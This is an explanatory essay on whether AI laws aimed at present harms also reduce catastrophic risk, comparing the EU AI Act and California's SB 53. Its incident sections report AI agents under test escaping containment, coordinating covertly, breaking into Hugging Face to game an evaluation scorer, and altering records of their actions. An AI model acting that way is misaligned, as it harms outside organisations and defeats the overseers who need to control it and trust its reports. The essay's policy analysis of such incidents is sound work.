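# Whether Governance Tools Built for Present AI Harms Also Reduce Catastrophic Risk

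## Present harms, catastrophic risks and the tools in question

Governments regulate artificial intelligence mostly with tools they already had or could adapt quickly: audits, impact assessments, incident reports, transparency duties, privacy and consumer law, liability, and statutes that sort AI systems by risk. Lawmakers shaped these tools around harms that AI products were already causing, such as biased hiring and leaks of personal data. Many researchers and officials worry as much, or more, about a disaster that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, helps cause. Governments included both concerns in the declaration that followed the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Whether laws built for present harms also make such a disaster less likely is disputed. Critics often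 object that these tools take effect only when a company releases a product, and that they miss unlikely but very large events.

### Two kinds of danger

A present harm is damage that AI systems in use already cause to people who can be named or counted. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, gives the example of an algorithm that large health systems and insurers used to pick out high-risk patients for a programme of extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that the algorithm passed over sick Black patients, cutting the number of Black patients identified for the programme by more than half. It used the cost of a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care, so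 the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

A catastrophic risk is the chance of a single AI-related event with mass casualties or enormous losses. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, gives the example of machine-learning models built to speed up drug discovery. Researchers adapted them to design chemical warfare agents and had 40,000 candidates in six hours. The exercise took place only on a computer and hurt nobody. The catastrophic risk is the chance that somebody with worse intentions does the same, then makes and releases one of the agents.

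Present harms and catastrophic risks differ in probability, size, who gets hurt and whether there is a track record. The health algorithm did harm every time a hospital ran it. A chemical attack with an AI-designed agent may never happen, but it could kill thousands of people, most of whom would never have used the model or heard of it. Obermeyer's team could measure what had gone wrong patient by patient, but there is no series of AI disasters from which to calculate a rate.

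The lack of a track record is a bigger problem for ordinary regulation than it may seem. In formal risk analysis, as Kaminski explains, risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. By that formula, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people carries the same risk as a certainty of one death a year. Over a decade, a regulator would count ten deaths from the certain harm but would have a 99.9% chance of counting none from the rare one, the same record a harmless product would have.

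The boundary between present harms and catastrophic risks is not perfectly sharp. Bengio and colleagues observe that some risks at the frontier already come with documented harms, while others are uncertain but could be severe. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The attack had an identifiable victim, and it came from the kind of model that people worry could cause a catastrophe. Policymakers also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. The 2025 edition of their report covered bias, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition dropped these topics to concentrate on the frontier.

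### The tools

Each of the tools has many legal versions, but the basic ideas are simple.

- In an audit, someone outside the team that built a system checks it against a standard, for example by testing whether a hiring tool rejects one group more often than another.
- In an impact assessment, the organisation that builds or uses a system writes down whom it could hurt and what it will do about it. Some laws demand this once, before launch, and others as a cycle that the organisation repeats for as long as the system runs.
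- With an incident report, a company notifies a regulator or a public database that something has gone wrong.
- A transparency duty obliges a company to publish or hand over information, such as its test results, its sources of training data or the fact that a customer is talking to a machine.
- Privacy and consumer enforcement means that public agencies, and sometimes private claimants, apply general statutes on personal data and unfair business practices to AI companies as they would to any other.
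- Liability allows an injured person to sue for compensation, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to take care.
- A risk tier is a legal category that fixes how heavy a company's duties are. The EU AI Act, the best-known case, bans some uses, puts heavy duties on others and leaves most alone.

### The case for overlap and the case for gaps

An early argument that these tools address both kinds of harm came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works mainly on what it calls societal-scale risks. Its one-page *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* (2023) takes three policies that others had proposed for present harms and argues that each would also help reduce catastrophic risk.

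On liability, the Center follows the AI Now Institute, a research group that had objected to developers of general-purpose AI using a standard disclaimer to shift responsibility to customers with far fewer resources to manage it. Better liability rules would help victims of algorithmic bias and misinformation, and in the Center's view they would also lead companies to prioritize safety. The Center also adopts AI Now's proposal for scrutiny across the whole product cycle, including the choice of training data. This would reduce bias and treat copyright holders more fairly. The Center adds that it may help prevent goal misspecification (giving a system an objective that differs from what its makers want) and would slow research on more capable systems. The last proposal is human oversight of automated decisions. A person who can overrule a biased decision may also be able to spot a hazardous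 system and switch it off in time.

These arguments are not equally good. The one about liability is ordinary deterrence, and it works for any kind of harm as long as the company can pay. The one about training data is thinner. Kolt illustrates goal misspecification with an AI system whose operators tell it to cut energy use at water treatment plants, and which does so by cutting off their power. The fault there is in the instruction, and no rule about data sources would have caught it. (With language models, which pick up much of their behaviour from their data, the Center has more of a point.)

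Human oversight often fails even against present harms. Kaminski describes NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of overdose. Its maker says that doctors and pharmacists make the final decision, but most US states require them to consult such screening tools or risk their licences. The police also use the underlying databases to look for people who prescribe too much, so the safe course for a doctor is to refuse the prescription. Kolt adds that when systems make very many decisions at high speed, having people watch them becomes prohibitively expensive.

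The Center for AI Safety called its list "nonexhaustive" and promised separate recommendations for future systems. It also made a political argument, that researchers who work on fairness and those who work on catastrophic risk want many of the same rules and would do better to ask for them together.

Kolt considers the same proposals and is less hopeful. He uses the writer Nassim Taleb's term "black swan" for an event of extreme impact that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. He finds three places where the American and European proposals of 2022 and 2023 did not cover such events.

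The first gap concerns general-purpose systems. A flaw in a model that thousands of other products rely on spreads to all of them. Similarly, in 2017 a single vulnerability in a common software framework exposed the financial records of 143 million consumers. None of the major American proposals mentioned general-purpose systems. The European draft that Kolt read did, but it exempted providers whose instructions for use ruled out high-risk applications. EU lawmakers later added duties for general-purpose models, so this part of his criticism is out of date.

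Another gap concerns proliferation and misuse. Models are far easier to copy than reactors, yet Kolt found nothing in the AI proposals to match the controls on aircraft sales, pathogen research or nuclear material. The European draft exempted systems developed solely for scientific research. Kolt points out that this makes little sense, because the drug-discovery models show that a research tool is as useful for making poisons as a commercial one.

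Kolt uses "systemic risk" to mean the gradual erosion of social and political institutions, for instance when recommendation algorithms push users towards more extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights addressed its protections to "you", the individual, and the European draft grew out of product-safety law, which also protects individual consumers. This focus on individuals leaves out harm to institutions, but such harm fits poorly under catastrophic risk, because slow erosion has no single event to which SB 53's thresholds could apply. "Systemic risk" has another meaning in EU law, where a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" is one of the most capable models.

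Kolt and the Center disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kolt calls individual protections necessary but insufficient, and several of his remedies are the old tools applied to a different target. He suggests that developers audit their systems and report the results to policymakers. He also complains that there was a database for incidents with deployed systems but none for incidents during research and development. The dispute is much more about what the tools should target and when they should start to apply than about which tools to have.

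### What AI law inherited from risk regulation

Both positions assume that AI law consists largely of managing risks in advance. Legislatures could instead have relied on bans, licences or lawsuits after the fact. Kaminski asks why most of them turned to risk regulation, which is meant to reduce danger across a whole population before anyone gets hurt, usually by influencing how a technology is designed.

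She finds several reasons in the legal literature. After an injury, it is hard to prove that an opaque system caused it or that the programmer could have foreseen it, and such lawsuits need expensive experts. AI harms can also take a long time to appear or fall on outsiders, which gives the company little reason to care. Rules that apply in advance avoid disputes over causation and can change the design for everyone. These reasons apply to catastrophes at least as well as to bias, and perhaps better, since compensation means little after a mass-casualty event.

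But the laws did not go that far. Kaminski compares five instruments: the EU's data protection regulation, the draft AI Act, a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST, a federal bill and a bill from Washington State. Several mention broad classes of risk, but the concerns common to all five are inaccuracy and bias.

The five instruments also use only some of the available regulatory tools. Kaminski sorts risk regulation into precautionary measures (bans, licences), assessment and mitigation, and measures for products already on the market, such as monitoring and recalls. AI law relies heavily on assessments, many of which companies carry out on themselves, and she calls the result risk regulation "lite". None of the five instruments sets up a true licensing regime. They also make little use of mandatory kill switches, emergency drills or thresholds at which an operator must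 shut a system down, the measures one would most want in a fast-moving emergency.

Kaminski argues that risk regulation comes with "policy baggage". Regulators who use it tend to assume that a technology will be used and that their job is to fix it, so they rarely consider whether it should be built at all. The approach works best on things that officials can measure. The legal scholar Daniel Farber, whom she cites, reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks, saying that the risk could not be quantified. Without lawsuits alongside regulation, regulators also lose the court cases that would show them where their standards are failing.

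Kaminski writes that risk regulation is arguably well suited to precautions against very large disasters, but that nobody can identify and measure all of them beforehand. Complex systems make this harder because their accidents often roughly follow a power law, with many tiny events and a few enormous ones. She quotes a physicist who describes a planet where heights follow such a law. Nearly everyone is very short, but occasionally a hundred-foot monster walks down the street. A regulator there who measured a few hundred inhabitants would have excellent data on them but would not know that the monsters exist. It is an assumption that AI accidents follow this pattern, because there have been too few large ones to check.

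### Three routes and four questions

People who claim that a present-harm tool "also helps" with catastrophic risk can mean three different things, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

The strongest claim is that the tool applies to the catastrophic hazard without changes. The Center's example is liability, which a court can impose whether the defendant's model was biased or helped cause an explosion. Supporting this claim requires showing that the law's wording covers the hazard and that someone could use the law in time.

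A weaker claim is that the tool would work if lawmakers redrafted it. A bias audit provides no information about chemical weapons risks, but a legislature could keep the auditor, the right of access and the penalties for obstruction, and change the test. Most of Kolt's proposals are of this kind. The open question is how much of the old tool would remain. If the test, the timing and the auditor's expertise all have to change, the existing law contributes little.

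The remaining possibility is that these tools help indirectly. A regulator that employs engineers to inspect hiring software will already have them when more dangerous systems appear, and a company that keeps good records for privacy reasons can use them to trace a runaway agent. This claim is easy to make but hard to test, and the effect can be nil or negative. Starting in 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to describe the broader impact of their research. Kolt cites an interview study which found that the statements had failed to confront the spread of dangerous technology, and that ethical review mainly gave researchers a reason to change what they wrote in their papers.

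Four questions help to tell which of these claims holds for a particular tool.

1. When does it start to apply? A frontier developer trains and tests a model, and often uses it internally, before any outsider can. A law that begins at release misses whatever goes wrong in that development stage.
2. What can anyone detect with it? Obermeyer's team found the bias in records of patients whom the algorithm had already scored. With a chemical weapon nobody can wait for the records, so the test has to show what a model could do, and it has to work for events that have never happened.
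3. What can it make a developer do? Under the Washington bill a state official had to approve an agency's assessment before the agency used a system. The federal bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, left companies to assess themselves. Both required an "assessment", but only the Washington version gave someone the power to say no.
4. Who can set it in motion? Outside academics exposed the health algorithm, and any patient it had passed over was at least a possible claimant. Before a catastrophe there is no injured person, and often only the developer's own staff know that anything is wrong. If the law depends on a complaint from a victim, it may have nobody to start it until it is too late.

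## When the rules start to apply: training, internal testing and release

Most product law begins to apply when a product is sold. This works well for toasters, which rarely harm anyone before they leave the factory. Critics of present-harm tools object that several of the ways a frontier model could cause a catastrophe arise during development, before there is anything to sell.

Theft is the simplest case. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without the safeguards that the developer meant to add before release. A developer can also lose control during a test, when a model acts on computers that the developer never meant it to reach. Developers also use their newest models themselves, for example to write software or run experiments. If a model sabotages that work, or an employee uses it to plan an attack, a law that starts at release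 does not apply.

Testing can be more dangerous than ordinary use. To measure how well a model can hack, its developer has to let it try, and a filter that blocks hacking would distort the result. OpenAI (2026) gave this reason for not using its product filters in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident.

A law that applies only from release can still change what a company does beforehand if it requires proof of earlier tests before a sale. Car makers, for example, crash-test cars before selling them. But this works only if the company wants to sell the model it is testing. A developer that builds a model purely for research, or keeps its best model to itself, would never have to provide that proof.

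### The words that start each duty

The EU AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Putting it into service can include a company's own use of an AI system in the EU, so some internal use may be covered. A developer that runs its model only in California does neither. MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, notes that the exclusion does not extend to real-world testing. The Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, such as a hospital testing diagnostic software on its patients.

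Article 55 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and these duties cover earlier stages. Providers must assess and reduce risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. They must also protect the model and its infrastructure against attackers, including theft of the weights, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks these providers must address.

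It is less clear when these duties begin. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reads Article 55 as applying only once the company has placed the model on the market. On that reading, a company has to answer for how it developed a model only if it releases the model. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, suggests otherwise. It exempts companies from the model duties where they use a model only for internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to them. Recitals help judges interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

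The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills part of the gap. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, and its duties to track, document and report serious incidents apply across a model's whole lifecycle, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the law firm act legal. OpenAI has signed the code.

Product liability is the clearest example of a rule that starts to apply at release. The EU revised its product liability directive in 2024 to cover software, including AI, but a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

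Data-protection law starts to apply much earlier. The EU's general regulation covers the "processing" of personal data, which means almost anything an organisation does with it, including collecting and storing it. A developer that gathers web pages full of names is therefore subject to the regulation before training begins. But whether the regulation applies doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. A company could train a model on chemistry texts that contain no names, and produce a system that helps people make nerve agents, without processing any personal data.

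SB 53 comes closest to a trigger designed for the development stage. Its definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. It also has a duty specifically about internal use, which California's Office of Emergency Services reproduces on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A large frontier developer must send the office "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

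SB 53's duty applies even if there has been no release, victim or accident. EU data-protection law also requires none of these, but SB 53's duty concerns catastrophic risk and does not depend on personal data. The duty is still modest, because the state receives only a summary of the assessment, through a confidential portal, and the provision gives no official the power to object to what the summary describes. The statute also does not define "internal use". An engineer who has a model write code is clearly using it, but a court might have to decide whether a company "uses" a model when it tests how well the model can hack.

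| Law | What starts the duty | Training and internal testing | Internal use | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general rules | Placing on the market or putting into service | No, except real-world tests | Only some use in the EU | Yes |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Probably placing on the market | Disputed; the voluntary code covers it | Disputed | Yes |
| EU product liability | Placing on the market or putting into service | No | Only some use in the EU | Yes |
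| EU data protection | Processing of personal data | If personal data is involved | If personal data is involved | If personal data is involved |
| SB 53, internal-use summaries | An assessment of risk from internal use | Unclear for testing | Yes | No, but other SB 53 duties apply |
| Computer misuse, negligence, nuisance | Harmful or dangerous conduct | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The Hugging Face incident

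Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into, runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the attack to its own research environment, where it formed in May, more than two months earlier. OpenAI was running agents, copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves, in separate test environments, and the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

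The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI now sells, and a more capable research prototype, which led the effort. OpenAI says it never meant to release the prototype. According to OpenAI's later report, the core of the attack began on 8 July, and the attack peaked between Saturday 11 and Monday 13 July (cited in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

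About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, sending some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents went on to take part in the attack. These figures come from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations that OpenAI asked to study the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July.

OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to get the solutions to the test. But METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers that looked right, and broke in mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get those answers accepted. Some agents altered the records of what they had done.

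Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, through a combination of signals in security alerts that it used AI to sort. It shut the intruders out, rebuilt the affected machines, went to the police and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its platform. It counted more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an autonomous system had run the attack, but it did not know whose model the system used.

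At that point, OpenAI did not either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI and the two research organisations published their full reports on 26 August.

OpenAI's statement of 21 July said that its security team had found the anomalous activity itself. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over its testing, says that by the company's own account, it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. Either way, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

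At a hearing on 10 August, John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, named three conditions that had combined to cause this (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The agents could pass information between tests, the prototype was unusually persistent, and the evaluation ran with reduced safeguards. The difficulty of the test probably contributed too. On the agents' message board, 93% of the tasks under discussion came from the hardest 22%. Some of the problems may have no solution, and OpenAI reported that its models came to think so, which seems to have pushed them towards cheating. The models were also given far more time to reason than they get when customers use them. Above all, OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers who were running the test.

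### Other test incidents in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which develops Claude, reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs. On 30 July it announced that it had found three cases in which Claude had got into the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the same Californian hearing that these were not escapes. An outside contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude that it had no connection. The organisations had names very like the invented ones in the test. One of the models involved was not a frontier model, so a law that applies only above a threshold of training compute could miss it even if the law applied early enough to cover testing.

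OpenAI has had more incidents than the one at Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the day before OpenAI took responsibility for that attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI later filed a report with the EU about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked, though nobody has shown any measurable harm there. California's complaint alleges intrusions into foreign government databases holding health information, and an attack in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own infrastructure. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has yet to prove its case, but if OpenAI did give that figure,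 it is hard to see the Hugging Face attack as an isolated accident.

Meta and Google had made no comparable disclosure when KQED reported in late July. KQED cautions that this does not mean nothing had happened at either company. Anthropic found its own cases only by searching old logs, so a company that has not searched could be silent in good faith.

### Which triggers the attack met

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers the incident. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that many of them think the Act's exclusion for research and testing puts the incident out of reach. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German article relaying Euronews reporting, cites a Commission official who holds instead that the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and the escape affects the EU market. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident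 Reporting* (2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

The Act's wording supports the sceptics on the prototype, which OpenAI never released or planned to release. The exception for real-world testing does not obviously apply, because the Act's definition describes a planned real-world trial, and OpenAI had planned an isolated test. The official's argument makes sense as policy, since the exclusion presumably exists because a contained test cannot hurt outsiders, but the text does not give that reason. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better basis for applying the Act. If OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market by mid-July, tests on it were no longer activity "prior to" release. Regulators could not make that argument about an attack by unreleased models alone.

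The Commission also had no power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August, almost three weeks after the attack ended. Stan (2026) explains in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that from that date the Commission's AI Office could demand documents, evaluate models and ask for access to them. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them.

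The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such a request can require any information necessary to show compliance with the duties on general-purpose models. Euronews reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, because the AI Office had found their voluntary answers insufficient. The Commission has not named the companies, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

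That question concerns the development stage, but the law it was asked under mostly applies from release. The AI Office can ask it because these companies also sell models in the EU, so they are providers and must show that they meet their duties. It would have a much weaker basis for questioning a company that trained a frontier model and kept it entirely in-house. So far the Commission has only asked for information and has not found that anyone broke the law.

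The prototype did not trigger product liability because it was never on the market. The directive would be of little use even for Sol, because the revised version covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and compensates natural persons, while Hugging Face is a company.

Data-protection law may have applied if the stolen material included personal data. Hugging Face was still checking this when it published its disclosure, and Lindsay later said that OpenAI had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data. Even if the law did apply, the main duty to report the breach would have fallen on Hugging Face, because it held the data. KQED points to the same imbalance in California, where a hacked company must reveal a breach but no comparable rule requires an AI developer to tell the public that its models did the hacking.

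SB 53 did apply to frontier developers in July, but outsiders cannot tell whether the internal-use duty helped. The summaries are confidential, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The schedule is also too slow to catch an event like this one. The attack began on 8 July and took less than a week, and a summary sent at the end of June would have helped only if OpenAI had already recognised the warning signs it was missing. SB 53's separate duty to report critical safety incidents did not apply, because OpenAI's agents had not killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes from the incident that the law needs better requirements for sharing information.

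An earlier trigger might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's containment and monitoring failed, and a law that covered testing would have helped only if it had made the company do these things better. Heavy legal requirements for every internal test could do harm if companies responded by testing less. Lindsay made a similar point when he told legislators that the lesson was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a developer that does not test a model for hacking will learn what it can do only after customers start using it.

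### Laws that do not wait for a release

Defenders of existing law have a good reply to the whole objection, because much of that law applies whether or not a product has been released. Breaking into somebody's computer is a crime even if the tool used is not for sale. Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it and resulting damage, and a company can be careless before release as well as after. Public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably endangers a whole community, does not require a product. California sued OpenAI under nuisance law and the state's unfair business practices statute, and its claims concern the way the company tested its models.

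Criminal law is the least promising of these. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's agents did, it would likely have violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that statute punishes people who access a computer intentionally, and no one has shown that anybody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked the two companies who should be liable when a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and neither answered.

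Negligence fits the facts better, because the missed warning signs are the kind of evidence a claimant looks for. But someone has to bring the claim, and Hugging Face has shown little interest in suing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's announcement that he was grateful for the collaboration. A public authority can bring a nuisance claim without waiting for the victim to act, which is one reason California's case matters.

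All of these laws also depend on someone noticing the incident. Hugging Face had the staff and AI tools to detect an intrusion over a weekend, and it chose to publish what it found. A small hospital might not have noticed the intrusion at all. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face published its findings.

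## Risk tiers: regulating by use and by capability

Most AI systems harm nobody, and no regulator has the staff to examine them all. A law built on risk tiers sets in advance which systems get attention and how much. The sorting test matters as much as the duties attached to each tier, because a dangerous system in a low tier escapes most of them. The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by use, and general-purpose models, which have many uses, by capability.

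### Sorting by use

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. EU lawmakers added the ninth ban in 2026. It covers systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and it takes effect that December.

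High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as the AI in a surgical robot. Others have uses listed as sensitive, such as scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and sorting CVs. The next tier has only transparency duties, such as making clear that a chatbot is a machine and labelling deepfakes. Everything else, such as spam filters, has no new duties, and the Commission thinks most AI systems pose little or no risk.

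None of the nine bans concerns weapons, hacking or loss of control. Among the use tiers, the high-risk entry for critical infrastructure comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. It covers safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Kolt's imaginary system, which saves energy at water treatment plants by cutting off their power, might fall under this entry. If so, its maker would have to test it for foreseeable failures and ensure an operator could stop it. But the maker could argue that an energy-saving tool is not a safety component.

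### A CV-screening tool under the high-risk rules

Suppose a software company wants to sell a supermarket chain a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act lists software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It makes an exception for tools that do only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a standard format, but never for software that profiles people, as a ranking tool does. The vendor therefore has to go through several steps before selling it.

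1. It identifies how the tool could foreseeably damage applicants' health, safety or fundamental rights, including through likely misuse, such as a recruiter using it to weed out older people. It reduces those risks and tests the tool against measures that it chose beforehand.
2. It checks that the training data is relevant and representative enough, and looks for bias. If the data consists of past hires and past managers preferred men, the tool will probably learn to prefer men too.
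3. It writes technical documentation and builds the tool to log its own operation.
4. It tells the buyer how accurate the tool is and where it tends to fail, and designs it so that a recruiter can understand, overrule or stop it.
5. It makes the tool accurate, robust and secure enough for the job.
6. It checks its own compliance, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and registers the tool in a public database.

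After the sale, the vendor must monitor the tool and report serious incidents. The supermarket chain must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell its staff and the applicants that it uses the tool. A public employer, such as a city council, must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision.

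These duties are well suited to addressing present harms. The data check would have given the health algorithm's maker a reason to ask whether cost was a fair proxy for illness, though nobody outside the company would have had to confirm the answer.

Suppose the CV tool runs on a frontier model that could also write malware. None of the six steps would reveal this, because each one refers to the tool's intended purpose. The vendor has to consider only how applicant-ranking software might be misused, so it could comply fully without learning anything about the model's most dangerous abilities.

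### Why a general-purpose model has no tier

One model can rank CVs, draft a wedding speech and look for security flaws in a company's network. Because it has no single intended purpose, a law that classifies AI systems by purpose has three poor options for regulating it.

Lawmakers could classify a general-purpose model by its worst possible use, but that would make every such model high-risk, including the weak ones. They could classify it by the uses its developer permits, but then a developer could avoid the duties by writing a disclaimer. The European draft that Kolt criticised had this flaw. Or they could regulate only the products that other companies build on the model, but that would leave a small software vendor responsible for defects in a model it cannot inspect.

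The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. National governments added some in December 2022, and the European Parliament wrote its own version in 2023, after ChatGPT became popular. The final Act, which became law in 2024, has a separate chapter for these models, with duties that do not depend on how anyone uses them.

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* explains. They must also give companies that build on their models the information those companies need. Most of these duties serve copyright holders and business customers. The duties that concern catastrophic risk apply only to the most capable models, so the Act needed a second test to identify those models.

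### The test for systemic risk

A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this standard is relative, a model that can help somebody make a nerve agent could stop meeting it once better models are released, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

To make the standard easier to apply, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computer chips perform. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 12 days. The count includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

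The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act allows for both. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model lacks the capabilities in question. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results, training data and number of users. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a model that should be designated. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on how well developers can still monitor their models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

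A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after the company learns that it will. The Commission interprets this as a duty on providers who know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. Notification can therefore come before training is finished, which is unusually early for a law of this kind. However, the duty applies only to providers under the Act, and a developer with no plans to sell in Europe could deny being one.

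Under Article 55, the provider must then evaluate the model (including by having testers attack it), reduce risks, report serious incidents and guard against attackers. As in the six steps for the CV tool, the company finds risks, reduces them and documents the work. But it must now assess what a model could do in anyone's hands, rather than how well a product does its job.

### SB 53 and the revenue line

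California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher, which would take the same 10,000 chips about four months. The law has no capability test, so it does not cover a model that needed less compute, however dangerous the model is, and a developer above the threshold cannot argue for an exemption. Only the legislature can change the number, although the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027.

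The law also varies its requirements by revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

Revenue is a fair measure of whether a company can afford a compliance department, but it doesn't show how dangerous the company's models are. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a model as powerful as anyone's. The revenue threshold is especially poorly suited to models used only internally. A company that keeps its best model to itself has less to sell, so it is more likely to fall below $500 million and be exempt from the one duty written for such models.

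| | EU high-risk systems | EU models with systemic risk | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law sorts | AI systems, by intended use | General-purpose models, by capability | Developers, by compute and revenue |
| Line | A list of uses and regulated products | As capable as the most advanced models; presumption above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties also need revenue above $500 million |
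| Who can correct a wrong result | The Commission can amend the list of uses | The Commission can add a model; a company can contest the presumption | The legislature |
| Main enforcer | National authorities | The Commission's AI Office | California Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same | $1 million per violation |
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 |

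### How good is compute as a warning sign?

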